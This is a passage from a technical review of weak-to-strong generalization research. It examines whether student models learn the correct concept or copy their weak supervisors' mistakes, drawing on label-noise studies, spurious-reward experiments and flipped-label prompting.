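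## Whether the correct concept is the most salient one

Stopping a student's training early helps only if the student learns the correct concept faster than it learns its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues proposed the salience hypothesis to explain when this happens. In their account, if the task is already salient in the student's representations, the weak labels don't have to teach the task and only have to indicate which of the many concepts the student represents is the intended one.

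Burns and colleagues do not define salience. They list a good definition among the questions they leave open, and their paper uses or suggests three stand-ins for it:

- **Prompting accuracy.** How well the model does the task when someone describes it in words, with few or no examples.
- **Linear-probe accuracy.** How well a linear probe does when it trains on correct labels.
- **Amount of change.** How little training has to alter the model before it applies the concept. They propose this as a property that the desired behaviour should have.

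If we call a concept salient because the student learned it from weak labels, salience can't also explain why the student learned it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring the stand-ins for salience before the student sees any weak labels, then checking whether they predict the performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues report prompting and probing results as averages over several tasks. These averages don't test the hypothesis, because they don't show whether the tasks with the highest scores were also the ones where students recovered most of the gap.

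### Two concepts that fit the same labels

A bigger problem is that prompting and probing measure only the correct concept. A small example shows why that isn't enough.

Code the true answer t and the supervisor's label s as +1 or −1, and suppose that they agree on 80% of examples. The average of s times t is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the labels split into two parts:

s = 0.6t + 0.8e

Here e is the error pattern, the part of the supervisor's labels that the truth doesn't account for, scaled so that its average square is 1. Solving for e gives t/2 where the supervisor is right and −2t where it is wrong.

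The student is a ridge probe with penalty 1. One of its features is proportional to t and another to e, on both the training examples and new inputs. A feature's strength is its singular value. By the shrinkage formula for ridge regression, the probe keeps a fraction strength²/(strength² + 1) of the labels' component along each feature.

| Strength of t | Strength of e | Score where the supervisor is right | Score where it is wrong | Student's accuracy |
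|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.60t | 0.58t | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99t | −0.99t | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30t | 0.28t | 100% |

In the first two rows, the truth is equally accessible, and a probe trained on correct labels would be perfect in both. Yet the first student corrects all of its supervisor's mistakes (PGR 1), while the second copies all of them (PGR 0). In the third row, the truth is harder to extract than in the second, but the student gets everything right because the error pattern is even harder to extract.

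The exact condition is simple. If the supervisor's accuracy is a, then on a mislabelled example the truth pushes the score the right way by 2a − 1 times the share of t that the probe keeps, and the error pattern pushes it the wrong way by 2a times the share of e that it keeps. The student overrules the label when

share of e kept / share of t kept < 1 − 1/(2a)

The limit is 0.375 for a supervisor that is right 80% of the time and one sixth for one that is right 60% of the time. One sixth is also the threshold at which the probe in the cats-and-dogs example began to memorise wrong labels. A more accurate supervisor therefore raises the limit on how strongly the student can represent an error pattern, but the limit never exceeds half the strength with which the student represents the truth.

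The amount of change distinguishes the two students in the first two rows. To reproduce a component of the labels, a probe needs a weight equal to that component divided by the feature's strength. To fit its labels exactly, the first student would need a weight of 0.06 on t and 8 on e, while the second would need 0.06 and 0.08. So this measure captures what matters, provided researchers also measure how much the model has to change to imitate its supervisor.

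Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than the small model's mistakes were for their students. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, and the students recovered almost none of the gap.

They also tried restraining the student during training, including with stronger weight decay and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how training can change each layer. None of these methods helped. If the correct concept always needed the smaller change, we might expect at least LoRA to favour it. But these were preliminary trials without careful tuning, and weight decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so the results are only weak evidence against the idea.

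### What prompting shows

Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two kinds of prompting on seven language tasks, using models from the GPT-4 family. Zero-shot prompts only describe the task, while five-shot prompts add five labelled examples. With correct labels, both kinds of prompt worked poorly in most model sizes but much better in the largest, where five-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so the largest models must already have learned most of what the tasks required.

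Accuracy was lower when the five labels came from a weak supervisor. This isn't surprising, since a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five labels right in only about a third of prompts. The largest students prompted this way still did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the loss term that rewards confidence generally did better than either method.

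These results support the idea that the largest models could already do the tasks. They are weaker evidence about salience, because the prompt names the concept. For science questions, the prompt asks the model to respond with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A student that trains on weak labels has no such instruction to rule out predicting the label the small model would give.

A pretrained model can have the correct concept without that concept being the most salient one, as happened with chess puzzles in experiments by Burns and colleagues. Their models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. But when strong models were fine-tuned on moves chosen by much weaker ones, some solved fewer puzzles than they had without fine-tuning, because training on the weak labels made them rely less on a skill they already had.

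Leakage is another difficulty, because the pretraining data very probably included questions much like those in the test tasks, along with good answers written by people. Burns and colleagues suspect that this helped prompting more than fine-tuning, and that it made the models' abilities easier to bring out than abilities that no human text displays. Hendrycks and colleagues could deal with a similar problem in images by removing the related classes and pretraining again, but nobody can easily do the same with a web-sized collection of text. Leaked labels can't be the whole explanation, at least for images, because in the AlexNet experiment DINO's pretraining used no class labels and the students still beat their supervisor.

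### Trying to raise salience

If salience causes the gains, raising it should increase them. Burns and colleagues tested this on the chatbot-preference task, where PGR had usually been only about 10%. Before training the strong model on the weak labels, they trained it further as a language model on the task's conversations and replies. This *generative fine-tuning* used both good and bad replies and ignored which ones people had preferred. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

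Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When each student was also stopped at its peak accuracy on true labels, PGR reached between 30% and 40%.

The extra training also improved the strong ceiling, so Burns and colleagues compared the new students with a ceiling that had received the same training. This is fairer than keeping the old ceiling, but PGR can still rise without the student overruling its supervisor more selectively. If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, a student 61% and the ceiling 70%, PGR is 1/10, or 10%. If the extra training then adds two points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 3/12, or 25%. A general improvement in the strong model would be enough to produce a gain of the size they report.

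In a second version of the experiment, the supervisors also received generative fine-tuning, and PGR again improved. If the supervisor, the student and the ceiling had all gained equally, PGR would not have changed, so the student probably gained something extra. That might be simply because a strong model learns more from the same additional text than a weak one.

There was also some leakage, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the training text contained examples of good answers even without the preference labels. Burns and colleagues expected the extra training to raise salience but did not measure it before and after. Their only evidence that it rose is that the students improved, so the charge of circularity is strongest here. Probes for human preference and for the supervisor's mistakes would have shown whether human preference became more prominent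 relative to the mistakes.

### Probes before and after weak labels

The probing experiment compared the models before and after fine-tuning on weak labels. Linear probes trained on the pretrained models with correct labels reached 72% accuracy, and full fine-tuning with correct labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on weak labels, froze them, and trained new probes on correct labels. These probes reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between the original probes and full fine-tuning.

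They were also noticeably more accurate than the answers of the students trained on weak labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read off the representations, even where the student's output layer got them wrong. Burns and colleagues propose first training on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracting it with a simpler probing method.

This appears to be the best evidence in their paper that weak supervision increases salience, but the probes tested only for the truth. If fine-tuning also made the supervisor's mistakes easier to read, the student might be no better off. In the two-concept example, suppose that training strengthens t from 1 to 10 and e from 0.1 to 10. A probe for the truth would show that it had become more prominent, but a student trained on the supervisor's labels would now copy all the mistakes it previously corrected.

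Pretraining might also have contributed little to the improvement. Most of the weak labels were correct, and a network trained on mostly correct labels can learn useful features for a task it didn't previously represent well. Researchers studying noisy labels had already observed this in networks that started from random weights.

### Features that survive wrong labels

In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used much the same procedure. They trained a network on noisy labels, froze it, and then trained a linear model on its representations using a small set of correct labels. They called the linear model's performance the *predictive power* of the representations.

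The difference from the network's own answers could be enormous. These are results for an image network trained with DivideMix, after 80% of the labels in the affected classes had moved to a particular wrong class:

| Dataset | Network's own answers | Linear model, 10 correct labels per class | Trained only on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 73.8% | 77.1% |

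The type of label noise explains the CIFAR-100 result. Each wrong label named the class after the correct one in the list. A network can fit such labels only by telling the hundred classes apart, so it learned good features even though it mislabeled nearly every image. The linear model then only had to rename the classes.

A theorem in the paper covers the case where the true label and the wrong label both depend on the same features h(x), and the true label is a linear function of h(x). In this case, a network whose structure suits the true task learns features from the noisy data that still predict the true label well. The proof assumes that the network's parts train one after another, which ordinary training doesn't do.

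Matters are different when the wrong labels depend on something else in the input. Li, Zhang and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-Easy, in which each picture has one pink pixel near a corner and the correct label is the pixel's position. For the wrong labels they used what the picture shows, such as a cat or a truck. With 75% of these wrong labels, the two kinds of network they tested behaved very differently:

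| Network, trained with DivideMix | Own answers | Linear model on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45.6% | 100% |
| Convolutional | 10.5% | 15.0% |

Both networks can learn the pixel task perfectly from clean labels, but the convolutional one needs more examples to do so. Its design suits recognising objects, so the wrong labels gave it a concept it could learn easily. This is the two-concept example in a real network. A network that can learn the correct concept may still fail to, because the outcome also depends on how easily it can learn the rule behind the errors.

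Li, Zhang and colleagues measure how easily a network learns a function by counting the examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. This measure doesn't depend on what later happens in noisy training. One could measure salience in a pretrained student the same way, by counting the correct labels it needs to learn the task and the labels it needs to learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes. The hypothesis would then compare these two counts and would no longer be circular, although the measurement would require correct labels.

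Predictive features don't always come from training, however. Even when every label described the picture rather than the pixel, a linear model on the fully connected network's features found the pixel's position 99.7% of the time. The labels hadn't taught the network to keep that information, so it had passed through from the input. The appendix to the same paper gives a similar case, in which a linear model on an untrained network made almost no error on a task about graphs. A high probe score after noisy training is more informative when compared with the score before it, which is why the 72% baseline in the language model experiments matters.

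### Decodable but unused

A concept can also be easy to decode from a network whose predictions depend little on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with correct labels and a misleading clue, the image background. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear in front of the matching background. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet and scored it on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

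| Birds on matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, mixed backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had learned to recognise the birds about as well as the one in the first, but it gave so much weight to the background that this knowledge often made no difference. In the 95% case, the network still relied on the background even though only the bird explained every label.

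The network had already learned the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues could correct it by retraining only its last layer on a small set of pictures in which birds and backgrounds were equally mixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped on the common combinations.

This counts against defining salience as probe accuracy. The correct concept was almost perfectly decodable in all three networks, but they varied greatly in how much they used it. Burns and colleagues cite the work as closely related to their own probing result, and both results indicate that a network's features can be better than its answers. However, the repair requires examples that break the link between bird and background. The equivalent in weak supervision would be correct labels for examples that the supervisor gets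 wrong, and the student doesn't have those.

The effect also appears without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy clue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. When the easy clue always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely and got every mismatched image wrong, but a linear model could usually still recover the harder clue from their features. The exception was the hardest pairing, a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck, where the two clues differed greatly in difficulty. In that case, a linear model could recover the vehicle well only if at least a few training examples broke the match.

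Later work suggests that retraining the last layer may not be sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

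### How training could make a concept more prominent

These experiments compare a network before and after training, without deriving what happens in between. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attempt such a derivation for a student that learns to predict rewards. They start from four assumptions:

- The input x stands for a prompt and a response, written as a vector of d numbers. The true reward is a sum over tasks, r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + …, so each task depends on a single direction θ.
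- Pretraining has given the student a group of neurons for each task, and a subspace of s dimensions that contains the task's direction. The student doesn't yet know which direction in the subspace is the right one. This is its latent knowledge.
- The weak supervisor is a small network that specialises in one target task. All its neurons point almost exactly along the target direction, and its outputs are close to the true reward for that task.
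- The student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the target subspace.

Each training step then works as follows.

1. The student produces an input, and the supervisor gives it a score.
2. The algorithm clips the score z to a small range and replaces it with z·exp(z).
3. Every neuron moves slightly in the direction that makes the student's output correlate better with the transformed score. The algorithm then rescales the neuron's weights to length 1.

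Let q be the alignment between a neuron of the target group and the target direction, where 1 means that they coincide. A random direction in s dimensions starts with an alignment of about 1/√s. In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128, so q starts at around 0.09, compared with 0.03 if the student had to search all 1,024 dimensions. Early in training, each step changes the average alignment to roughly

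q_new = (1 + ηc) · q

where η is the learning rate and c is positive for suitable neurons. The alignment grows like compound interest. The odd-looking transformation in step 2 is what makes this possible. Without it, the growth in each step would be proportional to a higher power of q. For the function in the simulation that power is 3, which would make the initial growth smaller by a factor of q², or about 128.

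Growth alone isn't enough, because stray inputs from other tasks push the neurons out of the target subspace. Most of the proof shows that this drift stays small compared with q until the neurons are well aligned, and that further training then shrinks it. By the main theorem, after about s^(3/2) steps, up to logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of the target neurons point almost exactly along the target direction. The number of steps depends on the size of the subspace, not the full dimension d. In the simulation, suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

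This gives rising salience a precise meaning. At the start, the student can only locate the concept somewhere within 128 dimensions, and by the end many of its neurons respond specifically to that concept. Unlike the 78% probe result, this also explains how the change happened. Awano and Suzuki also interpret generative fine-tuning as concentrating the student's inputs on the target subspace. They add that it might pull other tasks' neurons towards that subspace and make the student more likely to forget those tasks.

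But the theorem does not show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task, because the student's alignment error can't fall below a limit that includes the supervisor's own error. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the target direction while keeping knowledge of other tasks that the specialised supervisor never had. This differs from a positive PGR, which requires the student to get some examples right that its supervisor got wrong.

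The theory also doesn't include a strong competing concept. It assumes the supervisor's errors are small, of order 1/√s at most, so even a student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would end up close to the truth. In the two-concept example, this assumption would make e almost absent from the labels. The derivation therefore explains how training could strengthen a concept that pretraining has partly located, but not why the student would learn the truth rather than its supervisor's mistakes.

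The paper also claims that weak-to-strong training preserves the student's other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels. In the simulation, neurons for a second, related task kept their alignment of about 1.0 during weak-to-strong training. Under ordinary fine-tuning, many of them drifted until their alignment with the target task was about 0.8. But the two procedures also used different inputs. The weak supervisor scored inputs that the student had concentrated on the target subspace, while the correct labels came with inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions. In addition, only the weak scores went through the transformation. Training on correct labels for the concentrated inputs could presumably give the same protection.

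Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that they analyse only the first layer of the student. This leaves open whether the second layer would turn well-aligned neurons into accurate rewards for every task.

### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning allows a more extreme test of elicitation, because experimenters can remove all information from the feedback. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes solutions to problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the check with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

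A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model already had, or from how the training procedure acted on it. This looks like strong evidence for elicitation, but researchers disagree about what the training elicited.

The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards might then have made the model more likely to recall solutions it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such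 training activates memorisation shortcuts in Qwen2.5.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random or incorrect rewards left it unchanged or produced small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the expected answer format. Inverting the rewards made performance collapse. Qwen needed informative feedback on these problems, so the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 is not good evidence that random rewards bring out general mathematical skill.

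Contamination may not fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a standard limit on how far one training step can change the probability of an output. Clipping can favour outputs that were already likely, which for Qwen included solutions written in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping, but finds that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Its training problems come from datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources, so its authors believe they are free of contamination. *Checking the Checkers* includes a third explanation, that the gains depend on the model's strength, since they have also appeared outside the Qwen family. The review treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

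*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the model's contribution from that of the problems. One experiment trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, which contain no problem to solve or remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the instruction leads a model to produce some useful behaviour, which random rewards can then reinforce if the model is already capable of it.

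Results with spurious rewards therefore support a modest claim about elicitation, that training can make existing behaviour more frequent without any information about which answers are right. That behaviour may be a reasoning style, an answer format or a memorised solution. This is only loosely related to a student learning from weak labels. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, so even a random reward acts on what the model already tends to do. When a classifier is trained on random labels, the labels come from outside the model and favour no concept.

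## Random errors compared with errors the model can imitate

Random labels don't support any concept, but a weak supervisor's labels can support both the truth and the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier two-concept example, a student copied the mistakes when its features represented that pattern as strongly as the truth. So whether an error counts as random depends on both the student and the supervisor.

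### How a better representation can make mistakes easier to copy

Suppose a supervisor mislabels the longest 20% of prompts in a two-class task and labels the rest correctly. The student has unlimited data, and its features encode the true answer perfectly. If the features contain no information about length, every prompt seems to have the same 20% chance of a wrong label. The right label is then four times as common as the wrong one, so the student learns the correct answers. If the features also encode length exactly, the student can learn that long prompts always get the opposite label, and it copies every mistake.

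A student may also detect length only roughly, so it can pick out a larger group of fairly long prompts that contains all the errors. It then learns whichever label is more common in that group.

| Size of the group, as a share of all prompts | Wrong labels within the group | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no sense of length) | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 33% | 60% | 67% |
| 25% | 80% | 75% |
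| 20% (exact) | 100% | 80% |

In the third row, the student does worse than its supervisor because it extends the supervisor's mistakes to fairly long prompts with correct labels. The student represents the true answer equally well in every row. Only its representation of prompt length improves, and as it does, accuracy drops from 100% to 67% before recovering to the supervisor's 80%.

Better pretraining usually sharpens many features at once, including some that predict the true labels and some that predict the labeling errors. The example doesn't show which effect is larger, so that has to be tested by experiment.

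### Labels from other networks

In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) produced noisy labels in almost the same way as the weak-to-strong experiments did two years later. They trained 10 to 20 image networks, which they called raters, on about half of a dataset with correct labels. The raters then labelled the other half. For each picture, Gu and colleagues picked one rater at random and kept its label. They could raise the noise rate by training the raters for less time, which made them less accurate.

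The raters' labels resemble human ones slightly more than random flips do. Gu and colleagues compared them with CIFAR-10 labels from about 50 people per image, after raising the share of human errors to match. At a noise rate of 22%, the distance from the human labels was 0.30 for the raters' labels, 0.32 for noise with the raters' own transition matrix, and 0.34 for symmetric noise, where 0 means identical label distributions.

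Pretraining on ImageNet still helped against the raters' errors. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs, pretrained networks of three architectures were more accurate than randomly initialized ones, and they lost accuracy more slowly as the noise rate rose. On PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, pretraining gave no improvement under noisy labels. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between tissue scans and ImageNet photographs. Features that don't represent the correct concept well don't help the student become more accurate than its labels.

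This test is milder than a weak-to-strong experiment with one supervisor. Because each label comes from a randomly chosen rater, a mistake that only two or three raters make looks partly random. The raters also started from random weights, so their mistakes may have been harder for a pretrained network to reproduce than for another rater.

Gu and colleagues then compared the raters' errors with random errors at the same rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on labels with each kind of error, first normally and then with robust methods such as MentorMix, which gives less weight to examples whose labels seem wrong and blends examples as Mixup does. The numbers are test accuracies in per cent.

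| Task and noise rate | Ordinary training, raters' errors | Ordinary training, random errors | MentorMix, raters' errors | MentorMix, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 58.8 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 43% | 46.7 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 19% | 78.4 | 72.9 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| Cats and dogs, 20% | 85.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| PatchCamelyon, 23% | 75.7 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 |

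With ordinary training, the raters' errors were less harmful than random errors on CIFAR-100 but more harmful on the two-class tasks. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes raters make. Among a hundred classes, raters mostly confuse similar ones, so a wrong label still roughly describes the picture. With two classes, they mostly mislabel ambiguous pictures near the boundary between the classes, which a classifier most needs to get right.

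The MentorMix columns also show that the method added 17 points on CIFAR-100 at 25% noise when the errors were random, but only 3 when they came from raters. Random errors seem to hurt mainly because the network memorises them, which a robust method can largely prevent. A method that looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern finds far fewer errors when the errors themselves follow a pattern.

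Predictable errors are also easier to correct when some correct labels are available. Gu and colleagues supplied correct labels for 10% of examples and used them to train a small network to predict the correct label. Its inputs were the noisy label, an image classifier's output, and facts about the model that gave the noisy label, such as its architecture and length of training. On CIFAR-10 at 48% noise, training on the labels this network had corrected gave 73.4% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for a network that used the same 10% of correct labels without this correction.

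### Labels from keyword rules

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found a sharper contrast in text. They fine-tuned BERT on English news with randomly changed labels, and a multilingual BERT on Yorùbá and Hausa news headlines labeled by keyword rules. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to assign the class "Africa". They measured how often the rules were wrong by comparing their labels with human labels for the same headlines.

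Zhu and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on a held-out set of noisy labels was highest. They also trained each model until its training loss stopped falling.

| Training data | Noise | Clean labels | Noisy labels, stopped early | Noisy labels, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 40% symmetric | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| English news | 70% symmetric | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33% from keyword rules | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
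| Hausa headlines | 50% from keyword rules | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

BERT lost 9 points with 70% random errors and 10 points with 33% errors from keyword rules. Early stopping improved the result by 42 points in the first case and by less than 1 in the second. Using clean labels to decide when to stop would have added only another point or two on the headlines. Apparently, BERT was never at a stage of training where it had learned the topics but not yet the rules.

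The losses on individual examples support this reading. When training stopped, Zhu and colleagues tried to identify the wrong labels by their higher loss. They measured the chance that a wrong label has a higher loss than a correct one, which is 50% for guessing. With random errors, the score was well above 90%. It was much lower with keyword errors, which depend on a word in the headline that BERT can easily detect, so BERT was fitting right and wrong labels at similar rates.

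Against keyword errors, the best robust method improved on plain fine-tuning by less than 1.5 points, even though Zhu and colleagues gave one method the true transition matrix. That matrix doesn't identify which headlines contain the misleading keyword.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The datasets differ greatly in size, with 108,000 training examples in the English one and 1,340 and 2,045 in the other two. In the Hausa data, wrong labels also outnumber right ones in the class "Nigeria", so choosing the most common label would give the wrong answer there, whatever the errors depended on. The Yorùbá result is better evidence, because the right label is the most common one in every class and BERT still lost 10 points.

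### Changing the errors while keeping the accuracy

A more controlled comparison would change the kind of error while holding the model, the data and the noise rate fixed. Burns and colleagues ran several such experiments. The simplest used SciQ, a set of science questions, and linear probes on the features of one medium-sized language model.

The weak supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k features, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce anything its supervisor did. The supervisor trained on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student. Burns and colleagues compared three sets of labels:

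- **Fully imitable errors.** With the supervisor's own labels, the student improved little on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many mistakes.
- **Random errors.** When they flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student returned to roughly that supervisor's accuracy and stayed there.

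The mixture shows that the student removed the random errors and kept the ones it could imitate. It also shows how a good PGR can mislead. If a supervisor is right 75% of the time and someone flips a fifth of its labels at random, the labels are right 65% of the time. A student that reproduces the supervisor's original labels would be right 75% of the time. With a ceiling of 85%, its PGR measured against the flipped labels would be 50%, even though it would still make every mistake the supervisor made before the flips.

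In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on six sets of labels, each with a different pattern of errors. One set came from the weak model. They made the other five by flipping enough correct labels to match the weak model's accuracy. For each of these, they chose different examples to mislabel: random ones, those with the longest prompts, those with the shortest prompts, those on which the strong ceiling was least confident, and those it got right most confidently.

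PGR varied greatly between the error patterns, although all six sets of labels were equally accurate. When the labels contained the weak model's own errors, students often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes. They began copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. A weak model's mistakes therefore seem to lie between these two extremes, because a student can learn them, but more slowly than it learns a rule about length.

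In the third experiment, the extreme test, every prompt ended with a sentence giving the weak model's answer. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original prompts.

This is good evidence that salience has to be comparative. The added sentence gives the student no new reason to find science or ethics harder, and it doesn't change the student's pretrained knowledge. It only makes the supervisor's answer easier to predict, yet almost the whole gain disappeared. But the case is artificial, because a student normally has to work out from the question what its supervisor would get wrong. The experiment doesn't show how good the student would have to be at that before the gain vanished.

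### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agree with their supervisors. On two-class tasks, agreement reveals how many mistakes a student has copied, because a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right:

share of mistakes copied = ½ + (agreement − student's accuracy) / (2 × supervisor's error rate)

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of examples, its student is right on 76%, and the two agree on 84%. The student has then copied 63% of the supervisor's mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, students consistently had high agreement with their supervisors, often well above the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if students copy some errors.

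Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did, most clearly on the examples the supervisor had got wrong. Burns and colleagues had not expected this, because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels and were trained without early stopping.

In these experiments, better pretrained models were not better at learning the rival concept, at least relative to the truth. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for a pretrained model to fit when fine-tuning data are limited, and they cite similar findings from research on training one network to match another. Alternatively, the larger students might have been able to learn the mistakes but learned the truth even more easily. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, but probing students of different sizes for the supervisor's mistakes could.

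A student can copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes without getting more answers right. On chess puzzles, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, yet for a given supervisor, PGR fell as student size increased. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's move and choose another bad one.

The trend may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably find human mistakes easier to copy. They conjecture that, of two models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will generalise worse. If that is right, the results with small-model supervisors may be too optimistic. One check they propose is to have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

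### Flipped labels in prompts

Prompting experiments give some support to this worry. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models are better at following systematically wrong labels. They gave models prompts with 16 labelled examples per class, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and reversed a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows fully reversed examples should score well below 50%.

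Small models hardly changed their answers when the examples in the prompt had reversed labels. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance. The larger text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed, so it usually gave the reversed answer. Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning they could learn only from the examples.

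The two experiments involve different kinds of mistakes, which may explain why larger models follow reversed labels more readily but copy fewer of a weak supervisor's errors. Reversing every label changes only the names of the classes, so a model that knows which reviews are positive can follow the examples perfectly by swapping two words. To copy a weak supervisor's errors, a student has to predict which examples the supervisor will get wrong. The prompting result suggests that larger models pick up a simple, consistent rule more readily even when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that they would pick up a complicated one.

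Training after pretraining changes how far a model follows reversed labels, so its size and pretraining alone don't determine this. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of PaLM, a Google language model, fell to as low as 31% with reversed labels, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though no reversed labels were used in that training.

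*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn the reversed labels. With reversed examples, their answers matched the reversed label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance and consistent with the GPT-3 results. The paper also stresses a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but it defines this rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and its reverse. No answer to a two-class question can match both, so any model would score zero.

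### Remedies for noisy labels, tried on weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues tried remedies from research on noisy labels and robust fine-tuning, but most did not help in preliminary trials. One would expect several of these failures if the student can predict a large share of the errors.

One was *generalised cross-entropy*, a loss designed for noisy labels. If p is the probability that the student gives to an example's label, the loss is

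(1 − p^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label that the student considers 90% likely keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one it considers 1% likely keeps 4%. This suppresses wrong labels that surprise the student. A mistake that the student has begun to predict no longer surprises it, so the loss gives that label nearly full weight.

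Burns and colleagues also added random errors to the weak labels. Students then imitated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. The two-concept example suggests why. Its labels were 0.6t + 0.8e, where t is the truth and e is the error pattern. Flipping a tenth of them at random turns this into 0.48t + 0.64e plus random noise. Both terms shrink by a fifth, so the error pattern stays just as strong relative to the truth.

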